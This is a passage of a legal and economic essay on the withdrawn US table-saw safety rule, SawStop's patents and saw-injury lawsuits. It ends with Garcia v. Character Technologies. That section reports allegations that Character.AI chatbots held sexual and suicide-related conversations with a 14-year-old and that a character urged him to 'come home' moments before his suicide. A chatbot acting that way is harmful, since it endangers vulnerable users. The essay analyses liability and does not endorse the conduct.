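| Kind of saw | Expected life | Injury costs over that life | Saving at 90% effectiveness | Cost of the rule per saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | 10 years | $3,503 | $3,153 | $338–$1,210 |
| Contractor | 17 years | $5,750 | $5,175 | $531–$1,376 |
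| Cabinet | 24 years | $12,865 | $11,579 | $576–$1,276 |

The cost column includes manufacturing, replacement parts and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw at the higher price. It leaves out royalties to patent holders, which the CPSC treated as a transfer of money from one party to another.

The CPSC's headline range for net benefits is somewhat too high on its own assumptions. The agency said that flesh detection would remove 90 per cent of injury costs, but it calculated net benefits by subtracting the rule's costs from the full 100 per cent. Using the 90 per cent figure gives net benefits of about $1.11 billion to $2.07 billion. The rule still looks very good, but an opponent would have raised this kind of error in court.

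The estimated 49,176 injuries are the total for one year, and the rule could not have affected all of them until owners had replaced every old saw. The net benefit figure doesn't have this problem, because it covers the saws sold in one year over their whole lives.

A more serious doubt is whether the modular guards that the voluntary standard already required had made saws safer. The CPSC based its estimates on the flat injury trend instead of its 2017 survey, which had put the risk on saws with old guards at about seven times the risk on saws with modular guards. If the survey was right and half the saws in use had old guards, the average risk would be four times the risk on a modular-guard saw. Flesh detection on a new bench saw would then save about $790 instead of $3,153, which is within the range of what it would cost. The CPSC accepted that on this assumption the net benefits "would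 not be strongly negative and could be positive". The case for the rule therefore depended heavily on the flat trend.

Manufacturers also disputed the price of replacement parts, which the Power Tool Institute put at $36 a year and the CPSC at $14. The CPSC agreed that the higher figure could push costs above benefits by as much as $270 per bench saw, but its own table doesn't support this. An extra $22 a year comes to about $190 over ten years, and the net benefit per bench saw was at least $1,900 even at 90 per cent effectiveness.

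### Choice, complacency and small firms

Many woodworkers who wrote to the CPSC, including some SawStop owners, wanted saws with flesh detection to be available but didn't want the government to require them. Joseph Mohorovic, a commissioner who opposed the 2017 proposal, made the same argument in legal terms. He relied on the Fifth Circuit's swimming pool slide case, in which the court said that informed consumers who still choose a risk may well be judging reasonably.

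Adler replied that buyers don't have the information. They know that a saw blade cuts, but to understand the risk they would also need to know how likely an injury is and how it happens, and many users don't realise that kickback can pull a hand into the blade. He described Josh Ward, a high school student who by all accounts was following his training when a board caught in the saw and dragged his hand in. Ward lost two fingers and half the function of the others. Adler also said that table saw injuries cost other people roughly $1 billion a year through insurance premiums and taxes. That figure looks too high, since medical costs and lost work came to only $1.2 billion in total and injured people bear some of that themselves.

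Adler's answer works better for a first-time buyer than for an experienced woodworker who knows about kickback and seldom uses the saw. Some commenters asked the CPSC to measure risk per cut instead of per saw, but it replied that it lacked the data. The per-saw averages hide large differences between users. Someone who faces a tenth of the average risk has about a 0.49 per cent chance of an injury over ten years. At $80,650 per injury and 90 per cent effectiveness, flesh detection is worth about $356 to that person, enough to justify a price rise of $285 but not one of $700. The rule is therefore easier to justify for a busy cabinet shop than for someone who uses a cheap saw twice a year.

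Other commenters predicted that flesh detection would give users a false sense of security, making them less careful around the saw and then around other tools. The CPSC said it couldn't predict whether users would take less care, but it thought most would still fear even an unlikely amputation and want to avoid a small cut from a spinning blade. Its better argument was that if flesh detection works, a careless user gets a nick. SawStop supplied data on more than 7,000 activations with no severe injuries, which is a large number even though the company had good reason to present its record well. The CPSC said less about other tools, and someone who has grown careless on a SawStop is in more danger when they borrow a neighbour's old saw.

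The higher price could also put people in danger. The CPSC expected sales to fall by 17 to 50 per cent, and some people who didn't buy a new saw would keep an old one or cut boards with a handheld circular saw. The agency responded that the benefits would still exceed the costs if the rule were only 70 per cent effective. At that rate, the figures in its table give a net benefit of about $1,200 to $2,100 per bench saw, so the response seems adequate unless people switched to something much more dangerous than a table saw.

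The rule threatened small companies more. The CPSC counted 23 firms that supplied table saws to the US market, seven of them small. Most of the seven would have had to license the technology from a competitor or leave the market, though the firms that gave figures earned only about 1 to 8 per cent of their revenue from table saws. The CPSC believed that Shopsmith, whose combination tool had injured the plaintiff in *Greenman*, was the only small firm still making its saws in the United States. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) summarises a comment letter in which the office, which represents small firms inside the Small Business Administration, called the CPSC's analysis of those firms deficient and asked for all available information on licensing costs.

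In response to the 2017 proposal, the same office had suggested a compromise that would let a manufacturer keep selling saws without flesh detection as long as it also sold a model that had it. Buyers could still choose a cheap saw, and the safer kind would no longer come almost entirely from one company. The CPSC rejected the idea because it would address only some of the injuries and would be harder to enforce. It argued that the billion-dollar benefit came from taking the other saws off the market.

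Manufacturers might not have welcomed the compromise either. Richard Trumka Jr., a commissioner who voted for the 2023 proposal, suggested in a statement attached to the CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023) that they feared selling safer saws because it would expose them to lawsuits over their other models. A company that sold both kinds would, in effect, be proving that a safer design was available. He was guessing, but the guess was reasonable after *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), in which a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the maker of a saw without flesh detection.

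### Who controlled the technology

The dispute over patents began with failed licensing talks, after which SawStop thought that the manufacturers had turned it down together. In February 2014 it sued about two dozen manufacturers and affiliated companies under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, alleging that they had conspired to boycott its technology and to corrupt the private process that sets safety standards. A district court dismissed the case. In September 2015 the Fourth Circuit revived the boycott claim against some of the companies but agreed that SawStop had not plausibly alleged a conspiracy over the standards, according to Justia's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015). The manufacturers asked the Supreme Court to step in, but it declined, according to Pro Remodeler's *SawStop Antitrust Lawsuit Gets Supreme Court Boost* (2016). In 2018 the Fourth Circuit affirmed the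 judgment against SawStop's successor company in an opinion by Agee, *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated*, and no court ever found that there had been a boycott.

During that suit, SawStop was keeping a rival off the market. In July 2015 it asked the US International Trade Commission (USITC), which can block imports that infringe American patents, to exclude the Bosch REAXX. The USITC (2017) reported that its judge had found that the saw infringed two of the four patents in dispute. In January 2017 the commission barred Bosch from importing and selling the infringing saws. An appeals court upheld the decision in February 2018 (USITC 2019). Bosch still had no flesh-detecting saw on the US market in 2023.

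The ban undercut the CPSC's case for a performance standard. When the agency proposed the rule in May 2017, it cited two working systems as evidence that manufacturers could meet the test in more than one way, but the USITC had barred imports of one of them four months earlier. The rule would have let companies choose how to meet the test, but in practice most would have needed SawStop's technology. A performance standard for AI models would raise the same problem if only one developer's patented method could pass the test.

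In 2017, Adler was fairly relaxed about patent licensing. Gass and his colleagues had promised in their petition to charge a royalty of no more than 8 per cent of a saw's wholesale price, and later promised to license anyone who asked once the CPSC issued the rule. Staff estimated the royalty at $37 to $57 for a typical bench saw and $30 million to $35 million a year industry-wide, compared with injury costs of about $4 billion. Adler thought a formal agreement on licensing terms was unnecessary and that the CPSC had no legal power to impose one. The agency can't license patents or control prices, so it could have done very little if SawStop had broken its promise.

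The promise looked weaker by 2023. TTS Tooltechnic Systems, the German group that also owns the toolmaker Festool, had bought SawStop. Peter Feldman, the only commissioner to vote against the 2023 proposal, complained that the CPSC didn't know the status of most of SawStop's more than 100 patents or on what terms it would license them. In a letter to SawStop, published by the CPSC (2023), he quoted the agency's own economists, who expected that most firms would almost certainly have to license the technology and that weaker competition would raise prices. Stuart (2024) reported on the tool website ToolGuyd that several toolmakers, in comments on the proposal, had accused SawStop of refusing them licences. By then SawStop and the toolmakers had each accused the other of blocking a deal.

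Trumka suspected that some manufacturers had more options than they admitted. He wrote to Bosch, Hitachi, Stanley Black & Decker and Techtronic Industries, which had worked on flesh detection in a joint venture through the Power Tool Institute, to ask what rights they held. If they already owned a usable design, the monopoly objection would be much weaker. He wrote as an individual commissioner and did not use the CPSC's power to compel an answer.

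On 28 February 2024, SawStop committed to dedicate US patent 9,724,840 to the public on the day a rule took effect, because opponents had called that patent the key obstacle to making safer saws (SawStop, 2024). The offer covered only that patent. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (Feldman and Dziak, 2024) reports that SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard, told a CPSC hearing that he knew of no other patent that would hold competitors back, and said, "We are not a gatekeeper." When the commissioners pressed him to commit to licensing the rest on fair terms, he called the topic moot. Less than three months later, SawStop sued Felder, which CPSC staff had named as a potential competitor, over three other patents.

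That lawsuit made the monopoly objection the strongest argument against the rule as the CPSC had drafted it. SawStop was asking the government to require a feature while suing the companies that offered their own version. A rule with different timing or terms could have met the objection. Two of SawStop's patents had already expired by 2023. The CPSC proposed to give manufacturers 36 months to comply and rejected a longer period as unnecessary. Waiting until the most important patents expired would have delayed the rule's benefits by some years but removed most of SawStop's leverage.

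### The withdrawal

In 2024 lawmakers from both parties objected that one company owned the technology and that the rule would raise saw prices (Carrier Management, 2025). The CPSC's new leadership, with Feldman as acting chairman, agreed with them in 2025. On 20 August the agency announced that it would drop the table saw rule and five other pending rulemakings (CPSC, 2025).

The CPSC gave its reasons for the withdrawn rules as a group. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) criticised rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict choice, reduce competition or "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". The last phrase presumably refers to SawStop's German owner. The complaint is odd for table saws, since most of those sold in the United States come from overseas, chiefly Taiwan and China.

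On 16 September Ferguson (2025), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sent the White House budget office a list of more than 125 regulations that he considered harmful to competition, as an April executive order required. He supported the withdrawal of the table saw rule, and wrote that the "sole patent holder" of finger detection technology had proposed it to eliminate competition. He was giving his own views, not the FTC's.

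Ferguson had a point about SawStop's incentives, but he got some facts wrong. He credited recent press reports with revealing who was behind the rule, although the CPSC had published the petition for comment in 2003. SawStop also wasn't the only company with the technology. Bosch had sold a flesh-detecting saw, and Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* says Felder and Altendorf make sliding saws with active protection that gets around SawStop's patents. SawStop disagreed about the patents and sued Felder.

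Consumer groups objected to the withdrawal. The National Consumers League's *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards* repeated the CPSC's earlier estimates that there were 54,850 blade injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, and that flesh detection would reduce these injuries by 70 to 90 per cent. In his letter, Ferguson did not dispute the injuries or the technology's effectiveness.

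The CPSC formally withdrew the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 September. The notice gives a short history of each withdrawn proposal and states that the agency does not intend to issue final rules. It contains no argument about safety, cost, consumer choice or patents. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires the CPSC to withdraw a proposed rule if it finds that the rule is not reasonably necessary or not in the public interest, but the notice includes no such finding about table saws. The agency also did not retract its test results or its estimate that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by more than a billion dollars a year.

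A later CPSC would have to publish a new proposal to revive the rule. Without a rule, manufacturers may sell table saws with or without flesh detection, and the main legal pressure on them to add it comes from lawsuits by people injured on saws that lack it.

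## Injured saw users in court

Injured people were suing saw makers over missing flesh detection long before the CPSC dropped its rule. Two of these suits reached federal appeals courts. Federal courts decide injury suits between parties from different states under state law, so the result depends partly on where the accident happened.

### Osorio and the $179 saw

Carlos Osorio worked for a contractor who installed and repaired hardwood floors. In early 2005 his employer bought a Ryobi BTS15, a small benchtop table saw, at Home Depot for $179. On 19 April Osorio was cutting a board lengthwise when his left hand slipped into the blade. He was working without the blade guard or the rip fence, the rail that guides the board. He sued and won, and Ryobi appealed to the First Circuit in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011).

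Osorio argued that the saw should have had flesh detection. His main witness was Stephen Gass, who had shown his invention to Ryobi in 2000. Gass told the jury that it would add "less than $150" to the price of a saw. Ryobi's lawyers got him to concede that the system could trigger without touching anyone, particularly on wet or pressure-treated wood, which is common on building sites. The two sides also disagreed about whether such a small saw could absorb the shock of stopping the blade. The jury heard that Ryobi was itself working on flesh detection in a joint venture with its competitors, which probably weakened its argument that the idea was impractical.

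After eight days of trial, the jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million and found him 35 per cent at fault. In an ordinary negligence case, that finding would have reduced his award by $525,000. But the jury also found that Ryobi had breached the implied warranty of merchantability, a seller's unwritten promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. Massachusetts uses this warranty much as other states use strict liability. Osorio's carelessness did not reduce his damages for breach of warranty, so he kept the whole award.

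On appeal, Ryobi argued that Osorio should have had to present an alternative design that matched the BTS15 in weight, cost and other features. The First Circuit disagreed. Massachusetts juries weigh a design's risks against the cost and drawbacks of a safer one, but the injured person doesn't have to win on each point or prove that the safer design would pay for itself. The court cited an earlier snowmobile case in which the state's highest court upheld a verdict even though the injured person had not suggested any alternative. Ryobi would have had a better chance in a state that makes the injured person prove a reasonable alternative design, though Gass's testimony might have been enough to prove one there too.

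Ryobi also argued that the claim condemned every cheap, light table saw. Courts call this "categorical liability", which means holding a whole class of products defective because its dangers outweigh its usefulness, even though nobody can make a safer version. They usually refuse to do it, and the First Circuit had refused in a case about cigarettes. Ryobi said that a BTS15 with flesh detection would be so much heavier and more expensive that it would be a different product. It cited a 1990 decision about a bullet-resistant vest that covered less of the body so that the wearer could move more easily. The judges in that case had remarked that nobody could buy a convertible if makers could sell only the safest version of a product. Ryobi also relied on a 1974 decision that a Volkswagen microbus did not have to protect its passengers in a crash as well as an ordinary car did.

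The First Circuit rejected the comparison because categorical liability means liability where no alternative exists, and Osorio had offered an alternative. The lawyers had argued over it for hours in front of the jury. The jury heard that it would add weight and cost, and could have rejected it for those reasons.

This answers the point about the label but not all of Ryobi's objection. Some people buy a $179 saw because it is cheap, and by Gass's own figure flesh detection would have raised its price by up to 84 per cent. If every jury agreed with Osorio's, the cheapest saws would disappear, much as they would have under the CPSC's rule. The verdict was still economically reasonable, because by the CPSC's later estimates flesh detection would have been worth its cost even if it had cost more than four times Gass's figure.

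### Stollings and the inventor's motives

Brandon Stollings, a carpenter, was using a different Ryobi table saw on 9 May 2007 when the wood kicked back and his hand went into the blade. He lost an index finger and parts of other fingers. He had bought the saw only a few days earlier, according to *Ryobi Wins Table Saw Safety Litigation* in Woodworker's Journal. It came with the old kind of guard, and Stollings had removed the whole unit despite the warnings on the saw.

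Stollings claimed that the saw should have had either flesh detection or a riving knife. Ryobi answered that its guard met the industry standard and federal workplace rules, and that he should have used it. Ryobi's former chief engineer weakened that defense by testifying that he had taken the same guard off his own saw at home and fitted a riving knife.

Ryobi's lawyers spent more than half of their opening statement telling the jury that Stollings's lawyer and Gass were in a "joint venture" to sue manufacturers until they paid for Gass's patents. They said the lawyer had filed over 90 such suits, with Gass as the expert witness in every one. A Chicago jury found for Ryobi in August 2012 (Wheeler, 2014, *SawStop Table Saw Litigation*).

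A year later the Seventh Circuit (2013) threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. Ryobi was entitled to tell the jury that Gass stood to make money, since the jury had to judge his credibility as a witness. But the motives of Stollings's lawyers had no bearing on whether the saw was defective. The only evidence for the joint venture was a newspaper article, which was hearsay, and Gass denied that it quoted him. The judges also found that the trial court had wrongly excluded one of Stollings's experts and misinstructed the jury on whether something other than the saw was the sole cause of the accident.

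The Seventh Circuit ruled correctly, but Ryobi had some reason to be suspicious of an inventor's testimony. An inventor who testifies that a product is defective without his invention has an interest in the outcome, even if, like Gass, he takes no fee. After the Osorio appeal, Law360's *An Unreasonable Example Of Reasonable Alternative Design* (2011) asked whether an inventor could create a market for his product through expert testimony. It seems that he could try, and that the manufacturer's remedy is to challenge his figures and his credibility.

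One jury found against Ryobi and another found for it, in cases about similar saws, with the same inventor testifying. The verdict for Ryobi no longer counts, and the Seventh Circuit did not decide whether the saw was defective. In 2012 the trial judge told the Stollings jury that only one of the other suits had been tried to a verdict, and that the injured person had won it. The judge also told jurors not to treat that verdict as having any direct bearing on the saw in front of them. Each suit therefore starts from the beginning, and a maker that loses in Boston can go on selling the same design and defend it in Chicago.

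### When someone else removes the guard

Neither Osorio nor Stollings was using the guard, and neither appeals court thought that this settled the case, though it has settled others. Many of those others involve factory machines, because an injured employee usually can't sue an employer who pays into workers' compensation, the no-fault insurance scheme for injuries at work. The manufacturer is often the only party left to sue, even when the employer removed the guard.

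The leading decision is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (New York Court of Appeals, 1980). Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked for about three weeks at Plastic Jewel, which moulded plastic beads. The moulding machine had a safety gate with a Plexiglas window, and electrical interlocks kept the mould from closing unless the gate was shut. Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads directly onto a continuous nylon cord, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window to pull the cord through. In October 1971 Robinson's hand went through the hole while the machine was running, and the mould closed on it.

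The jury put 40 per cent of the liability on the manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, and the rest on the employer. New York's highest court reversed and dismissed the case. It held that a manufacturer must sell a machine that is safe when it leaves the factory, and that this one was safe because the accident could not have happened with the gate intact. Manufacturers must plan for some unintended uses. A screwdriver's shank, for example, should be strong enough to open a tin, since people will use it for that. But the court held that a manufacturer isn't responsible when someone deliberately bypasses a safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

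Reed-Prentice knew that Plastic Jewel altered its machines. Its representatives had visited the plant and seen two identical machines with holes in their gates, and it had written to complain. Judge Fuchsberg, who dissented, compared the sale to handing a loaded gun to a child. He pointed out that this was the fourth such machine Reed-Prentice had sold to Plastic Jewel, which had altered all the earlier ones in the same way. An expert had described two fixes, one costing $200 and the other $400 to $500, on a machine that sold for $28,000.

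The dissent seems right on those facts, because Reed-Prentice knew that its customer could not make its product with the gate intact, and it could have solved the problem for less than 2 per cent of the price. The majority worried that makers would end up insuring every owner's alterations. That is a good reason to protect a maker that doesn't know what its customers are doing, but it doesn't apply to Reed-Prentice.

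Later New York decisions have narrowed the defence without abandoning it. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), a 16-year-old, Jessica Bowers, lost an arm when her jacket caught in a tractor-driven machine for digging post holes. The machine's owner had removed a plastic shield and never replaced it, although a new one cost $40 and took half an hour at most to fit. The jury awarded about $8.8 million and put 30 per cent of the fault on the owner and 67 per cent on the companies that designed, made and sold the machine. The court upheld the verdict because the owner had removed a shield broken by years of hitting the ground, rather than a working one to suit himself, and there was evidence that the shield was badly designed. An engineer admitted that it had sometimes touched the ground in field tests, but nobody had tested whether it could withstand this.

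Judge Smith dissented. He thought the case was plainly the same as Robinson's, because an intact shield would have prevented the accident and the owner had ignored warnings in large letters. He has a point that the owner's share of the blame looks low. But a shield that wears out in ordinary farm work differs from a sound gate with a hole cut in it, and a manufacturer can find out by testing whether its guard will wear out in ordinary use.

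New York courts also make an exception for guards that are meant to come off. The New York Appellate Division's *Lopez v. Precision Papers Inc* (1985) distinguished the hole in Robinson's gate, a permanent change, from removing a guard to make a machine more versatile or easier to clean. In *Hoover*, the state's highest court confirmed that an injured person can defeat the defence by showing that the maker purposely built the product to run without the safety feature. New York courts also refused to let a baler's maker blame an added service platform for a worker's death without a trial, because the maker's own operating manual had encouraged owners to add one.

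These exceptions matter for table saws because some cuts require removing the guard. They may also matter for open-weight models, whose developers expect others to modify them.

### Warnings that worked as a defence and warnings that were missing

In February 1995, Wilson Hood bought a Ryobi miter saw, which has a blade that the user lowers onto the wood, for repairs around his house in Maryland. The next day, the saw's guards stopped the blade from passing all the way through a piece of wood about four inches high, so he took out four screws, removed the guards and finished the cut. He kept working without them for about twenty minutes, until the blade flew off the saw, partly severed his left thumb and cut his leg.

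Hood had read the manual and most of the labels, and he was familiar with power tools. He said he thought the guards only kept fingers and clothing away from the blade, and he argued that the warnings should have told him they also kept the blade on the saw. In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation* (1999), the Fourth Circuit upheld a ruling for Ryobi made without a trial. The saw and the manual carried at least seven clear warnings never to use the saw without the guards, and following any of them would have prevented the accident. The judges thought that a label listing every possible consequence would be too long for anyone to read. Ryobi had sold thousands of these saws, and Hood could point to only one similar accident, about fifteen years earlier.

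His claim about the saw's design failed as well. The court held that, under Maryland law, a maker doesn't have to predict that an owner will disobey a clear warning, and an owner who does so causes his own injury. The judges added that a maker can't escape liability for a bad design just by putting a warning label on it. They contrasted an earlier Maryland case, *Klein v. Sears*, in which the maker had sold a saw without blade guards and relied on warnings such as one to keep fingers out of the path of the blade. Those warnings were too vague to excuse the missing guards. A maker should design for momentary lapses of attention, but removing the guard and continuing to use the saw is the owner's decision.

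That distinction is sensible, but it fits table saws less well than miter saws. The court observed that the vast majority of buyers never take the guards off a miter saw, whereas table saw owners often remove theirs. The Fourth Circuit's reasoning about warnings would probably still protect a table saw maker in Maryland, because it depends on what the owner was told, not on how often owners disobey.

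Luis Liriano was 17, had recently come to the United States, and had been working in a New York supermarket for a week when he was told to grind meat. Hobart, the grinder's manufacturer, had sold it with a safety guard, but the supermarket had removed the guard, and the machine carried no warning that it needed one. In September 1993 the grinder caught his hand, and he lost the hand and part of the forearm, as Judge Calabresi described in the first federal appeal.

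Because of *Robinson*, the trial judge dismissed Liriano's design claim and sent only his warning claim to the jury. The jury assigned 5 per cent of the liability to Hobart and 95 per cent to the supermarket. At a second trial, Liriano was found one-third responsible for his own injury. If Hobart's 5 per cent applies to the remaining two-thirds, its share of the total fault was about 3 per cent.

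In 1998, answering a question from the federal judges, New York's highest court held that a maker could be liable for failing to warn even when someone else's modification ruled out a design claim. It left open whether Liriano's own case was strong enough, and the Second Circuit decided that it was in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999). Hobart argued that everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous. The court replied that a warning can also tell people there is a safer way to do the job. For example, a driver who can already see that a road is steep can still use a sign pointing to a flatter one. A new worker might know that the grinder could hurt him without knowing that it was supposed to have a guard, or that he could ask for one.

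Hobart also argued that Liriano had not shown a label would have made any difference. The Second Circuit held that he didn't initially need to. If a missing warning makes a certain kind of accident more likely and that accident happens, the maker has to produce evidence that the warning would not have prevented it.

Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, criticized both parts of the decision. Bowbeer was a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M and Killoran a partner in a law firm, so they were not neutral, but their objection about causation is a good one. Liriano could not read English, and by the time of the accident the grinder had lost a label telling users to keep their fingers out and push the meat in with a stick. A label about the guard might also have been lost, or he might not have understood it. The best reply is that a colleague might have read it and told him, or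 that the supermarket might have hesitated to remove the guard, which had been riveted on for more than thirty years.

The duty has limits even in New York. In *Scardefield v. Telsmith Inc* (1999), the New York Appellate Division held that a quarry worker could not rely on *Liriano* after he was hurt through an opening that someone had made in a gear cover so workers could grease the gears without stopping the machine. New York courts also require no warning of an open and obvious danger, although, after *Liriano*, the existence of a safer alternative may not be obvious even when the danger is.

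### How far a removed guard protects the maker

A maker usually isn't liable when it sells a tool with a well-made guard and clear warnings and someone deliberately removes the guard. It is more likely to be liable if the guard was badly made, the tool was built to run without it, the maker encouraged its removal, or the tool carried no warning that the guard mattered.

States disagree about a maker's liability when it could foresee that a user would remove a guard. In New York, foreseeing the removal, or even knowing about it, is not enough to make the maker liable. In Massachusetts, Osorio was allowed to show that people commonly remove table saw guards and to argue that Ryobi should have designed for this. The First Circuit considered this evidence plainly relevant to his share of the blame. Fuchsberg's dissent in *Robinson* cited decisions from New Jersey, California and Michigan to support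 treating a buyer's misuse as one factor among several.

A table saw user injured with the guard off has difficulty identifying a safer design that would have worked without it. New York judges have rejected the obvious candidate, an interlock on the guard, as a matter of law because it would make some cuts impossible, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Absence of a Safety Device Which Would Reduce the Functionality* (2015). A riving knife would not have helped Osorio, whose hand slipped. Flesh detection avoids both problems. It also changes the basis of the claim to a feature the saw never had. The maker can still argue that the guard would have prevented the accident, and juries may well agree.

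### What the suits changed in the market

Some injured people received money from the suits, but the suits did not lead manufacturers to put flesh detection on most table saws. When the First Circuit ruled in October 2011, no major toolmaker had adopted Gass's system. Bosch later introduced its own version, but it did not stay on the market. Riving knives did become common, but the industry's voluntary standard had required them before Stollings's case came to trial.

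A rough calculation shows why lawsuits put only weak pressure on manufacturers. If all 90 suits that Ryobi's lawyers counted had ended like Osorio's, with an award of $1.5 million, the total would have been $135 million. At $150 a saw, that would pay for flesh detection on 900,000 saws, which is probably about a year's sales for an industry with ten million saws in use. The suits were spread over several years, and most would have settled for less or failed. A manufacturer that considered only its legal costs would have kept selling saws without flesh detection.

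Osorio and Stollings both alleged, as Commissioner Trumka later suspected, that toolmakers were also motivated by fear of lawsuits over their other saws. Ryobi said that Gass's terms were unreasonable and his system expensive and unproven. Both explanations could be true. The legal fear was partly misplaced in Massachusetts, where the First Circuit rejected an argument that the best proof a safer design is feasible is that it is already on the market. A maker there therefore gained less than it might have hoped from keeping the safer saw out of shops. The fear would have been more realistic in a state that requires proof of a reasonable alternative design.

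The suits may have had little effect on the regulator either. According to Torts Today (2011), the CPSC voted 5–0 to begin rulemaking on the same day that the First Circuit upheld Osorio's award. The appeal ruling therefore can't have prompted the vote, although the jury's 2010 verdict might have helped prompt it.

The cases about removed guards encourage toolmakers to add warnings rather than redesign their tools, because a label costs almost nothing and can win a lawsuit. After *Hood* and *Liriano*, a maker that wants to protect itself has reason to print a clear warning that the tool must never run without its guard, and to mention that a guard exists. Hobart had been putting such warnings on new grinders since 1962, and had to pay in *Liriano* because that grinder was older and had none. But if labels on saws work no better than the one on lawn mowers, the cheapest way for a toolmaker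 to avoid liability may prevent few hand injuries.

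## Chatbot makers in court

People who sue chatbot makers claim defective design and missing warnings, much as injured saw users do. Nobody doubted that a Ryobi saw was a product, but a chatbot's maker can argue that the chatbot is a service, which could put it outside strict liability, and that its output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was one of the first judges to address these arguments, in her order of 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

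### What Garcia alleged

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a character he believed he loved had urged him to come home to her.

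Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the founders had earlier developed the language model LaMDA. According to her complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left in 2021 to start Character Technologies. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, which hired the founders back.

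Her claims included strict liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the companies had not directed their conduct at Garcia herself. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim, so Conway did not decide what caused Sewell's death.

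### When a chatbot app is a product

Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Florida follows section 402A, which doesn't define "product" but gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas or words as products. For example, they rejected strict liability for a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing and for the text and pictures of Dungeons & Dragons.

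Conway found a better precedent in a Florida case about the ride-hailing company Lyft. A Lyft driver had hit someone, who claimed that the app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it conveyed. Conway likewise held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that the harm came from the app's design. She classed the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. The design problems she listed were the failure to check users' ages, the lack of a reporting tool or any way to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms, which included stuttering, writing "uhm" and displaying the dots that show someone is typing.

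Mannerisms such as "uhm" are hard to classify as design or content, because they reflect a design choice that affects every conversation but are also part of the text. Conway made the distinction even less clear by reasoning that the harmful conversations were only possible because of the design defects. Everything a chatbot writes depends on its design, so this reasoning, taken literally, would turn every complaint about content into a complaint about design.

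Law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between an app's design and its expression nonsensical. He argues that an app's design is part of its maker's expression, and that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He is right about borderline cases, but the distinction still works in clear ones. A jury can decide whether an app needs an age check without reading any conversations, but it would have to read the conversation to decide whether a reply was too sympathetic.

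He also argued that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. In June 2025, a month after the order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. His argument no longer holds as a blanket rule, although requiring age checks is harder to justify for a general-purpose chatbot than for a pornography site.

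### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive the characters' output. Conway let the companies invoke their users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to video game characters and to people on social media, and she thought they had not explained why the similarities mattered.

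In her view, speech has to express something. She relied on a question from Justice Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners let a language model decide what is hateful. An algorithm that the owners write to remove posts with a particular message, by contrast, carries out their choice.

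Goldman replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only question is who is speaking. He thinks the defendants invited the confusion by relying on listeners' rights, which let them avoid saying that they were the publishers. They might want to deny being the publishers if someone sued them for defamation. His criticism is persuasive, because a reader's interest in a text doesn't obviously depend on whether a person wrote it. But even if the output is speech, Garcia's complaints about age checks and reporting tools could survive, since neither is about what the characters wrote.

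The defendants asked for permission to appeal early, and the court refused in July 2025, according to the National Law Review.

### The duty to control a risk

To win in negligence, Garcia also had to show that the companies owed her son a duty of care. In Florida, nobody is normally liable for another person's suicide unless they had taken custody of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the companies had no physical custody of Sewell. Conway found a duty under the more general rule that people who create a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control it. Google's staff had warned that users might read too much meaning into a language model's words, and the companies controlled the app.

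Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, notes that Florida sets a low bar for this duty and that other states may be stricter. She also points out that a company's internal safety tests can become evidence that it foresaw the harm. This gives companies a reason to test less, though not a strong one, because courts also count risks a company should have known about. The requirement of control is easy to meet for a hosted chatbot but much harder for an open-weight model.

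### Google as the supplier of a component

Garcia sued Google as a component maker, which is close to how Sharkey would treat model developers. A supplier can be liable if its component is defective, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and that integration made the product defective.

Conway wrote that the claim against Google could not rest only on Character Technologies having used technology similar to LaMDA, since Google had made that technology public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had built the first version of the startup's model and supplied the cloud computing and specialised chips the app needed to run. Conway found these allegations enough to let the claim go ahead.

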